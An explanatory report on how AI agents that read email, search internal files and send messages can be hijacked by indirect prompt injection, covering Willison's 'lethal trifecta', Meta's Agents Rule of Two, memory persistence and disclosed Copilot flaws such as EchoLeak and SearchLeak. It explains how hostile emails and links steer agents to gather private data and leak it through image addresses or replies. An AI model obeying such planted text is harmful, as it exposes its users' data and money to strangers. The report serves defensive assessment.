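# AI agents that read email, search internal systems and send messages: the risk of the combination and how to assess it

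## How an email agent works and how a message can take it over

An AI agent is a large language model that chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function with a name and a few inputs, such as one that reads the inbox, searches the shared drive or sends a message. A chatbot without tools can draft a reply for its user to copy, while an agent can handle the whole exchange. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a coworker's message, works out what the user might want to say and sends the response itself.

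Such agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, which can browse the web, book travel and send email, on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. OpenAI's Dots can also send email if the user connects an account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported its extension to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that it is on by default for companies using ChatGPT Enterprise. Workplace figures are less precise. In October, Microsoft said that daily users of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold in a year but gave no new user total, as Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.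 The growth figure also does not separate people who let Copilot handle their email from those who don't.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee opens an agent and types "what needs my attention today?" The model's input already contains other text. The developer has written standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the surrounding software has added a description of each tool the agent may call. The employee's question goes in after these. Together they make up the contents of the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The window doesn't yet contain any information about the employee's day, so the agent has to look that up.

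The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a request to list the messages received since yesterday evening. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs it with the employee's own permissions and writes the result back into the context window. Engineers use the term retrieval for fetching outside text when a task needs it, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. The window now holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the question and perhaps twenty emails, including some from colleagues, one from a customer and one from a person nobody in the office has heard of.

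The model then processes the whole text again. An email mentions a contract due for signature, so the model outputs a call to the file search, and the software adds the contract below the email. This loop continues until the model outputs an answer for the employee instead of another tool call. Here, the answer is that the contract needs a signature by noon and the customer is still waiting for a date. If the employee has allowed it, the agent may also use the sending tool to tell the customer that a date is on its way.

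No one scripted that sequence; the model chose the file search because of a sentence in an email. Choosing steps this way is a large part of what makes an agent useful, but it also gives whoever writes an email some influence over which tool the agent calls next and what input it gives that tool. Usually the influence is harmless and the user wants it. The influence also lasts, because retrieved text normally stays in the context window for the rest of the session, the agent's continuous run. A message the agent read at the first step is still part of the input when the model writes the reply at the last step.

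### Why the model cannot reliably tell its user from a stranger

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly generates the next token. The system prompt, the employee's question and the stranger's email all end up in the same sequence; as Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "everything eventually gets glued together".

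Developers enclose each block of text in special markers called role tags, which record whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags are also meant to establish which text has priority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use tool output as information without ever following instructions in it. An email that the agent retrieves arrives as tool output. If the tags worked as intended, the agent could use the information in a stranger's email but would never obey it.

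Ye and colleagues examined models' internal activations as well as their replies, and found that the models only weakly separate text with different role tags. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the activations. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. The team then gave the models text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers put the probability that this was user text at between 79 and 88 per cent, so the style had largely overridden the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers registered the least confusion to 70 per cent where they registered the most.

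The same weakness appears without an attacker. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name, each from a different source. If the models went by rank alone, they would always follow the user's instruction over one in a tool result. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model trained to rank developer messages above user messages, followed the user's instruction in 69 per cent of the replies that followed one of the two. The largest Qwen model did so in 73 per cent, or 65 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The position of an instruction in the input, and whether it was in the same message as the conflicting one, also affected which one the models followed. By a keyword count, only about 3 per cent at most of the replies that followed one instruction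 over another flagged a conflict or hedged.

Those percentages cannot be assumed to apply to an attack on Muse or Copilot, because the instructions were mostly one line long, none was malicious, and the study left out the closed commercial models. The study does support the narrower point that the source of an instruction influences whether a model follows it, but does not determine the outcome.

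Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection after the language programs use to query databases. The remedy was to send the database its command and the visitor's data separately, so that the data can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such remedy exists for current language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate categories for data and instructions. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain passages, or mark other passages as data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL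 injection, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that people can induce to use its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves.

Developers do tell agents to ignore any instructions they find in email, and this helps somewhat. But Willison argues that a warning that works in testing may fail later, because a model does not behave identically on every run and an attacker has endless ways to phrase a request. Legitimate email is also full of instructions from other people, such as "Please send me the figures before noon." An assistant that discarded that message would fail to tell its user what needs attention today. The agent therefore has to separate the requests its user would want it to act on from those its user would not, relying largely on text that the senders wrote.

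### Indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison named this weakness "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He had seen examples posted the day before by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction, and the model followed it instead of translating it.

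Goodside had supplied both the task and the hostile text, so nobody came to harm. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker and the user need not be the same person. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, a document or an email and wait for somebody else's application to retrieve them. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the agent follows the planted instructions as if its user had given them. The team demonstrated it both on test applications they had built with GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where web page text that was invisible to human visitors could steer the assistant reading the page. They compared processing retrieved text to running program code from an unknown author. They also described a possible attack, which they did not present as a finding, on personal assistants that read email,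 have access to personal data and send email.

In a simple case from David C's post, a recruiter asks a model to score a candidate's CV against a list of requirements, but the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter does nothing unusual.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, usually to get text that the vendor has trained it to refuse. The harm Willison has in mind from jailbreaking is mostly embarrassment for the vendor. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be ordinary, such as forwarding an email. A model shouldn't refuse to forward email on principle, because whether forwarding is harmful depends on who asked for it and who receives the message. A model's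 record of refusing dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a hostile message. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two problems tend to dismiss both as the vendor's concern.

Not everyone uses the term "prompt injection" in the same way. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking source, such as the system prompt.

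### The Email-Bot scenario

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises unread messages from all kinds of senders, searches older mail for updates and context, and sends replies or follow-ups on the user's behalf. In the example, an attacker sends the user a spam email containing instructions for the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The bot follows these instructions, using its tool for sending new mail.

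An attacker can exploit the loop described earlier without a password or a flaw in the mail server, because mail servers are designed to accept messages from strangers. The spam stays unread until the user asks for the morning summary and Email-Bot retrieves it with the other messages. The attacker's words are then in the context window, in the same stream as the user's question. If the model follows them, its next tool call collects private mail, and a later one sends that mail to the attacker's address. Security specialists call this unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider exfiltration.

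Email-Bot makes calls like these every day. The software that carries them out receives a properly formed request from a valid account to use a permitted tool, with no record of who originated the request. The user may well still receive a normal-looking summary. Meta adds that an attacker could use the same control over the bot for other purposes, such as sending phishing messages to the victim's friends.

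Two product features make the risk somewhat greater than in Meta's sketch. First, some agents save notes from one session for use in the next. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that planted instructions copied into such a memory could outlast the session in which the agent read them. A fresh context window would then give no protection. Second, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on a conversation. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to those addresses, a stranger could email the agent directly.

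Email-Bot is hypothetical, but Willison lists more than a dozen real products in which researchers have found the same kind of data theft. Meta attributes the attack's success to three things the bot could do in a single session: read a stranger's text, access private mail and send messages. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Meta's rule would allow an unsupervised agent at most two of the three.

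## Why the three capabilities are dangerous together

Willison wrote his June 2025 post for people who build agents out of tools from several suppliers. Its argument is short, and most of the later disagreement is about how to respond to it.

### Willison's argument

A model may obey instructions in any text it reads, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent has some chance of directing it. If the agent has access to private data, it can fetch that data for the attacker. If it also has an outbound channel, it can send the attacker what it fetched. Willison concludes that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines all three capabilities.

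An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has all three capabilities. The attacker reaches the model through untrusted content, and the hijacked agent needs access to private data to have anything worth sending. Without an outbound channel, the agent may still gather the files, but they stay inside the organisation. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can therefore approve a dangerous agent even if they judge each tool correctly.

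In a small demonstration in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), researchers gave an agent one add-on that reads mail and another that sends it, then asked it to check the inbox and handle what was needed. The inbox held a phishing email from a supposed business partner, and the agent sent data to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending add-on and repeated the request, the attack failed. This single case illustrates the argument but can't show how often such an attack would work.

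Willison thinks there is "a very good chance" that a model will obey a planted instruction. The argument holds even if the chance is much lower, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If a filter stops 99 per cent of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the filter stops 95 per cent, the chance is over 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is lower than these figures if the attacker repeats a failed message and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

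Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls 99 per cent a failing grade in application security. He was answering an article in *The Economist* that urged AI developers to copy Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Redundancy works well against random faults, but an attacker keeps looking for the message that gets through, so Willison holds that only removing one of the three capabilities reliably prevents data theft.

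Vendors mostly broke up this combination when researchers reported flaws in their products, usually by closing the outbound channel. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes it easy to combine the three capabilities, and a single connection sometimes provides all of them. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, read private code repositories and publish proposed changes.

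### From Chromium's rule to Meta's

Browser developers had already faced a similar problem. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the open-source project behind Google Chrome, allows code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Unsafe languages include C and C++, in which a programming mistake can let hostile input corrupt the program's memory. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it resembles his own. Chrome's security team generally refuses new features that have all three properties. To comply, a developer can rewrite the code in a memory-safe language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. Some older code still breaks the rule, and Chromium gives the networking process on Windows as an example.

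Meta cited both Chromium's Rule of Two and Willison when it published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. The analogy between the two rules is imperfect. A Chromium developer can rewrite an unsafe component, but in an agent the component that mishandles hostile input is the language model, and nobody has a safe version of it. Meta in effect takes the unsafe model as given and splits Chromium's "high privilege" into what the agent can reach and what it can do.

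The exact properties in Meta's rule are these:

- **A:** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally".

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three capabilities within a session, where a new session means a fresh context window. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply only until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

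Property C is wider than Willison's outbound channel because it covers any action that changes something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers*. His own formulation covered only data theft, and he thought a hijacked agent could do some even nastier things.

The rule also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C to use the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to B, gaining access to internal systems and losing its ability to communicate. Meta omits the engineering details and advises developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C.

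### How email, search and sending map onto the rule

Incoming mail roughly corresponds to A in the rule, internal search to B and sending to C, but the email agent's tools overlap.

| What the agent does | Obvious property | Property it can also bring |
|---|---|---|
| Reads incoming mail | A | B, because the mailbox holds private messages |
| Searches internal files | B | A, if outsiders wrote or altered any of the files |
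| Sends a message | C | |
| Shows an answer containing a link or an outside image | None | C, because following the link or loading the image contacts an outside server |

An agent that can only read and send email already has all three properties that make the combination dangerous: it reads messages from strangers, it has access to private information such as contracts, salary letters and password resets, and it can send that information out. Adding internal search increases how much an attacker could take.

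Internal search can also let in hostile text. Company drives hold CVs, supplier invoices, customer complaints and documents shared by partners, so a search can return a stranger's text even if the user never asks about email. In Meta's example of an internal coding agent, which can access sensitive systems (B) and change them (C), every data source is filtered according to who wrote it. An organisation can only apply that filter if it knows who wrote its documents.

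Removing an agent's sending tool does not necessarily stop it from sending data out. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak stolen data, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. The requested address can contain the data. For this reason, the travel assistant in Meta's example may visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. An agent can also leak data through a shared database if it can write to a table that the attacker can read.

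Exposure to untrusted content differs from the other two capabilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines its "lethal trifecta" pattern by private access and external communication alone, and treats exposure to untrusted content as the way an attack arrives. An assessor can read an agent's permissions from its configuration, but whether the agent's input is hostile depends on who can write to the places it reads. For an agent that reads ordinary business mail, the safe assumption is that untrusted content is always present.

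### Three restricted versions of Email-Bot

Meta shows how Email-Bot could meet the rule by giving up any one of the properties. The choices are far from equal.

In the AB version, the bot can read all mail and search the inbox, but it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A hostile email may still take over the model and make it collect private messages. The attack fails when the bot tries to send them out, provided the developer has also blocked leaks through images and links. The user gives up unattended replies to new correspondents, which may be most of the benefit for a sales office. A hostile email may also still put false information in the bot's summary, since Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lesser harms that the rule does not address. Meta also warns that people may confirm a warning without reading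 it, which matters a good deal when approval is the only barrier. Even so, Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the three capabilities to remove.

The BC version keeps searching and sending but processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. If the filter works, hostile text never enters the context window, so the model can't follow instructions in it. But the bot also ignores new customers, job applicants and anyone else who writes for the first time. And because the filter checks the sender rather than the text, hostile text can still get through if a friend forwards a stranger's message or an attacker takes over the friend's account. Willison calls removing untrusted content "pretty difficult" because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

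An AC version would read anything and send freely, but with no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment used for training. A hijacked bot could then do no meaningful damage, but it also could not do its job, because the user's mailbox is private data. AC suits Meta's web research assistant much better, because that agent runs in a restricted browser without the user's logged-in sessions and receives little information about the user beyond the initial request.

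In practice, the choice for a working email agent is therefore between limiting who can write to it and limiting what it can send without a check. The rule excludes an agent that uses the contents of the mailbox to answer strangers unattended.

### Harm without data theft

Willison had praised the rule, but he soon added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* objecting that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with that combination can do harm even without access to private data, and he saw no way to add an exception without losing the simplicity of "at most two".

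One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism of the label in an online discussion, and Meta replaced "safe" in the diagram with "lower risk". The author wrote that the rule sets a minimum bar for preventing the worst consequences of prompt injection and was never sufficient for security. The author also clarified that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds secrets. An agent without B may therefore change things and send messages only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a sandbox.

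That answers most of the objection, but the assessment then depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The invoice includes an added instruction to pay Mallory £1,000. If the agent obeys, the user loses money although no secret has leaked. An assessor who reads B as "private data" could decide that this agent has only A and C and let it run unattended. On Meta's clarified reading, the bank account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. An email account that can send phishing messages to the user's friends is also a sensitive system, because the friends trust the account regardless of what its archive contains.

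Dongol also proves that leaks and unwanted actions need separate checks. Suppose an agent may fetch only one approved web address, with no data attached. An attacker cannot steal data through that channel, but can still make the agent fetch the page when the user's task does not call for it. In other designs, every action looks like one the task would produce, but its contents leak private data. A product that has passed a data-theft test may therefore still let an attacker spend the user's money.

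### What "at most two" guarantees

Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk. If one of the three properties is truly absent, the agent cannot complete the attack chain, even though the model is just as likely as before to obey a hostile email. Meta calls the rule a supplement to established practices such as least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires). The rule does not protect against the agent's own mistakes.

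*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states this reasoning mathematically, with a proof checked by computer in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. A leak occurs when an attacker can use an injection to tell which of two possible values of a private fact, such as two account numbers, the agent holds. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak would also occur with the reference agent. An assistant told by its user to send the calendar to anyone requesting a meeting can therefore pass, because disclosing the calendar is part of its plan.

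Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor, ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call. If the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the agent is relatively secure for every plan the user's task might produce. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the times when the model follows injected instructions are fixed in advance, and that the plan is fixed before any untrusted content arrives. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, as Email-Bot's does. The theorem therefore supports the principle behind Meta's rule, but its guarantee doesn't cover agents like Email-Bot, which need it most.

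Timing turns out to matter as much as the number of properties. Take an agent that reads a stranger's email, reads a private record and at some point loses its sending tool:

- If it loses the tool after reading both, the email can make it send the record first.
- If it loses the tool between the email and the record, the record is safe, but the email can still extract anything private that was in the agent's memory at the start.
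- If it loses the tool before reading the email, the attack has no opening.

Meta's one-way switch follows the middle sequence because the agent reads the internet while it can still communicate and opens internal systems only afterwards. This is sound if the session starts with no private data. Saved preferences, notes from an earlier session or a confidential detail in the user's request would violate that condition, so an assessor should check for them before accepting the switch.

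A monitor that withdraws the payment tool when the agent opens an invoice stops an injection in the invoice from triggering a payment, but it also prevents the agent from paying a legitimate bill. Dongol notes that a monitor which denied every call would pass the security test, so developers must measure separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Narrower restrictions block less legitimate work but give less protection. For example, an agent limited to approved payees can pay their bills, but an injection can still make it pay one of them twice.

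### Text that outlives a session

There is a good reason for Meta's condition that each session start with a fresh context window. Dongol examined an agent that works in a loop and regains its tools at each turn while the old email is still in its context. That agent fails, but starting a new session at each turn fixes this because it removes the hostile text before the agent regains its tools.

Saved notes can defeat a limit of two properties per session. Suppose that on Monday an agent in the AB configuration reads a stranger's email and, following instructions in it, saves a note about how to handle invoices. On Tuesday a BC session loads the note, searches private files and sends messages. Counted separately, each session has only two properties, but the note has carried the stranger's instructions to an agent that can read private data and send it out.

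Current designs can let an attack persist in an agent's memory. *ASTELD* (2026), a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, describes how an attacker could make the agent alter its memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) finds that agents of this type store their memory as plain text with no integrity check and treat it as authoritative at the next start. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares modern agents to operating systems, partly because they keep state between sessions, and argues that they acquired such functions well before the protections that normally go with them.

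Meta's wording leaves it unclear whether saving a note counts as changing state under C. If it does, an agent with A and B is not allowed to write to its own memory without supervision, which would surprise many users. If it doesn't, the Monday and Tuesday sessions both comply. A stricter reading of A would close this loophole by treating any note written after the agent has read untrusted content as untrusted, so that a session that loads the note has property A from the start.

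Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, apply similar reasoning within a session. Properties are "sticky" in their proposal, so an agent that has read untrusted content keeps that property even after losing access to the source, and any sub-agents inherit it. The system sets a price for extra access and multiplies it by 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and by 3 when it has two. It refuses to grant the third. The scheme assumes that the agent's memory and caches disappear when the session ends, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot follow data passed to an unrelated party. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which bans dangerous pairs of actions within a session, similarly assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. Neither assumption holds for an agent with lasting memory.

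Text also travels between agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an accounts team in which each agent follows Meta's rule but the team as a whole breaks it. One way to reduce this risk is to restrict what an agent may pass on. In *L3M* (2026), a separate agent with no private data and no network access reads a web page and returns one of three permitted words. Each answer can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence from the page, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more. A hostile page can still cause the agent to return the wrong word, but it cannot send the main agent a paragraph of instructions unless the main agent also reads the page.

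### Boundaries outside the model, or better models

Software other than the model enforces all these restrictions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that only this kind of enforcement can provide a guarantee. If a system decides which text is an instruction solely from the content of a single stream of tokens, an attacker can write text that has whatever feature the system has learned to look for. The paper concludes that some hostile text will pass as a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness if it reads the same stream.

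Bhattarai and Vu's "above zero" result is modest. It rules out a guarantee based on training alone, but they do not claim that every agent will fall to an attack or that training is useless. Their proof is a sketch that depends heavily on the premise that attackers can imitate any feature of text. They propose that the model only suggest actions from a fixed list, while ordinary code checks each suggestion against written policy and against labels recording where the data came from. For example, the code would block an email containing confidential material unless an explicit, recorded step had released it. A completely hijacked model could still suggest a forbidden action but could not carry it out.

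The guarantee depends on the quality of the policy, and Bhattarai and Vu admit that a policy is difficult to write. An agent allowed to email a client can still send that client something harmful. Bhattarai and Vu also set targets for the design, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions, but they report no measurements against those targets.

Others hope that better-trained models will make such safeguards unnecessary. Meta's rule allows for this with the word "until", and Meta is researching whether oversight agents could take over some of the approvals that people now give. Bhattarai and Vu reply that even a perfectly well-intentioned model cannot verify who wrote a text, because its input does not contain that information in unforgeable form. They are right about verification, but a good assistant does not always need it. A human secretary cannot authenticate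 most incoming letters either, but would refuse to send the payroll to an unknown address because the request is absurd. A model with similar judgement would stop many attacks, but it would have more trouble with requests that look like ordinary business, and nobody could put a firm limit on how often it would fail.

As of late 2025, there was little evidence that defences could reliably stop prompt injection. Willison describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers still hoped that tougher testing would lead to reliable defences, but Willison did not expect any soon.

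Models have improved since then. After two days with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026) judged it arguably smarter and therefore more suspicious of malicious instructions. But he had also watched it invent its own ways of taking screenshots and collecting measurements to fix a stray scroll bar, and he was alarmed by how far it might go if an attacker did get through. A more capable model may fall for fewer hostile emails but do more damage when one works, so a lower attack success rate alone does not show that an organisation can safely drop the rule.

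## Flaws disclosed in deployed assistants

Researchers have repeatedly stolen data from real products that combine the three capabilities, which supports the argument that the combination is risky. They usually report the flaw privately to the vendor and publish it once the vendor has fixed it. Many such flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which rates how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely it is.

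Four sets of findings from 2025 and 2026 all concern Microsoft's Copilot products. They can be used to compare successive flaws and fixes within that product family, but not to compare vendors.

### EchoLeak: theft through an assistant that could not send email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, chats and files. Aim Labs, the research team at the startup Aim Security, spent about three months working out how it operated and reported a flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on Aim's report, dates the complete fix to May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, the day Microsoft issued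 its advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with no attachment or malware. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot could read everything the employee could. Following the email's instructions, it put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser or Office program loaded the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service passed the request, which contained the data, to the attacker's server.

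Aim called the attack zero-click, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, nothing happens until the employee asks a question, although Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which could suggest that the email worked without any action by the victim. The need to use Copilot makes little practical difference for anyone who uses an assistant every day.

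Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot could not send email on its own. The ability to send data out came from the program that displayed its answer. An assessor who checked Copilot's tools for one that sends messages would have found none, and could have concluded that Copilot had only two of the three capabilities.

Microsoft already had a classifier to detect hostile instructions in incoming text, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The attack got past all three, which Gruss attributed to the unpredictability of AI and the number of places an attacker could try. This fits Willison's objection to layered defences. But the list of approved sites was sound in principle, since it did block a direct request to the attacker's server. The theft succeeded only because the list was too broad and included a service that would forward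 such a request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, later changes removed some links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly let organisations exclude external communications from the material Copilot uses in certain contexts. The second change resembles the version of Email-Bot that reads only email from trusted senders, and has the same drawback. Reddy and Gujral also recommend labelling outside text and telling the model never to obey it. The role-tag experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that labels alone are enough.

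The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ because only Microsoft's counts the attack as crossing from one security domain into another and letting the attacker alter some information. Both scores are based on an attack that was easy, needed no account and exposed highly confidential data.

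People also disagreed about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia (2025), in Aim's report *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, named the technique "LLM Scope Violation" and presented it as a major advance. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, replied that the pattern was familiar and didn't need its own name. Many earlier leaks required the victim to click a link, so Aim's claim that EchoLeak was a first rests on its not needing a click. Willison's reading is more useful to an assessor because it implies that the weakness comes from the combination of capabilities and not from a quirk of Copilot. Gruss similarly told Goldman that other companies' agents could have the same flaw, though he offered this as a concern, not a finding.

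### A customer-service agent that replied with customer records

Customer-service agents can send messages by design, so an attack on them doesn't need the indirect route for getting data out that EchoLeak used against Copilot, which had no sending tool. Zenity Labs, a security research team, built a replica of an agent that McKinsey & Co had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. The original agent had served as a flagship example of the product. Zenity sent the replica an email containing planted instructions, and it replied with customer data from Salesforce, a widely used customer-records system.

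Microsoft fixed the problem in late April 2025 and Zenity published its report on 7 July, according to *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* from Office 365 for IT Pros. The article gives no severity score and mentions no real attacks.

This case is the closest of the four to Email-Bot. The attacker needs neither a hidden channel nor an unwitting employee, and an email reply can hold far more than an image URL. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the danger as the theft of large quantities of data.

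The remedy also differed, because a customer-service agent has to answer customers and Microsoft could hardly stop it from sending messages. Microsoft most likely added a filter against hostile prompts, according to the article. Zenity warned that such a filter stops the attack as described but that no classifier or blocklist is sufficient. The agent's builder can also let it look up only the records of the customer who wrote in. A hostile email could then extract little that its sender was not entitled to see, provided the agent could reliably check who the sender was. Microsoft can't add this restriction with a central patch, because it is part of each agent's design.

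Zenity attacked a replica of McKinsey's agent, so its result applies to the platform and to this general design. McKinsey's own agent may have had other safeguards. The article expresses suspicion of security companies' reports, since so many are written to promote the company, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. The other cases here call for the same caution, because sellers of security products found all of those flaws. Microsoft's fixes and advisories are valuable partly because Microsoft had the most reason to dispute the findings.

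### SearchLeak: a different way in

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, calendars and files. The attacker sent the victim a link that pointed to a genuine Microsoft address and contained a request to Copilot. When the victim clicked, Copilot carried out the request as if the victim had typed it.

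In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then relayed the request to the attacker. A subject line alone can be useful to an attacker because subject lines often include security codes, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often remain valid for several minutes. The attacker could also have obtained meeting details and any files that the victim could open and Copilot had indexed.

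SearchLeak and EchoLeak both used Copilot and sent data out through an image, but the hostile text reached the model differently. In EchoLeak it arrived in a retrieved email, which the model should have treated as information, while in SearchLeak a link entered it as the user's own request. A model that perfectly separated its user's words from everyone else's would have resisted EchoLeak but still followed the instructions in SearchLeak. Filtering email for hostile instructions would not have been enough to stop SearchLeak either, because the attacker could send the link through any messaging service. An assessor listing the sources of untrusted content should therefore include links that can fill in a request for the user, as well as the mailbox and the shared drive.

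Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated the flaw critical on its own scale. Its CVSS score was 6.5, which is a medium rating. The Next Web confirmed that score in both Microsoft's record and the national database. A copy of the advisory in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 and lists the attack as needing no user action. The attack that Varonis demonstrated needs a click, so the lower score fits it better. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

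Varonis had earlier found an attack called Reprompt, which used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that this kind of link also worked on the business product, which is supposed to have additional safeguards. Two months after SearchLeak, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another attack chain found by Varonis, which combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's memory.

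### ReLeak: one entrance and three exits

The team that found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three new zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot.

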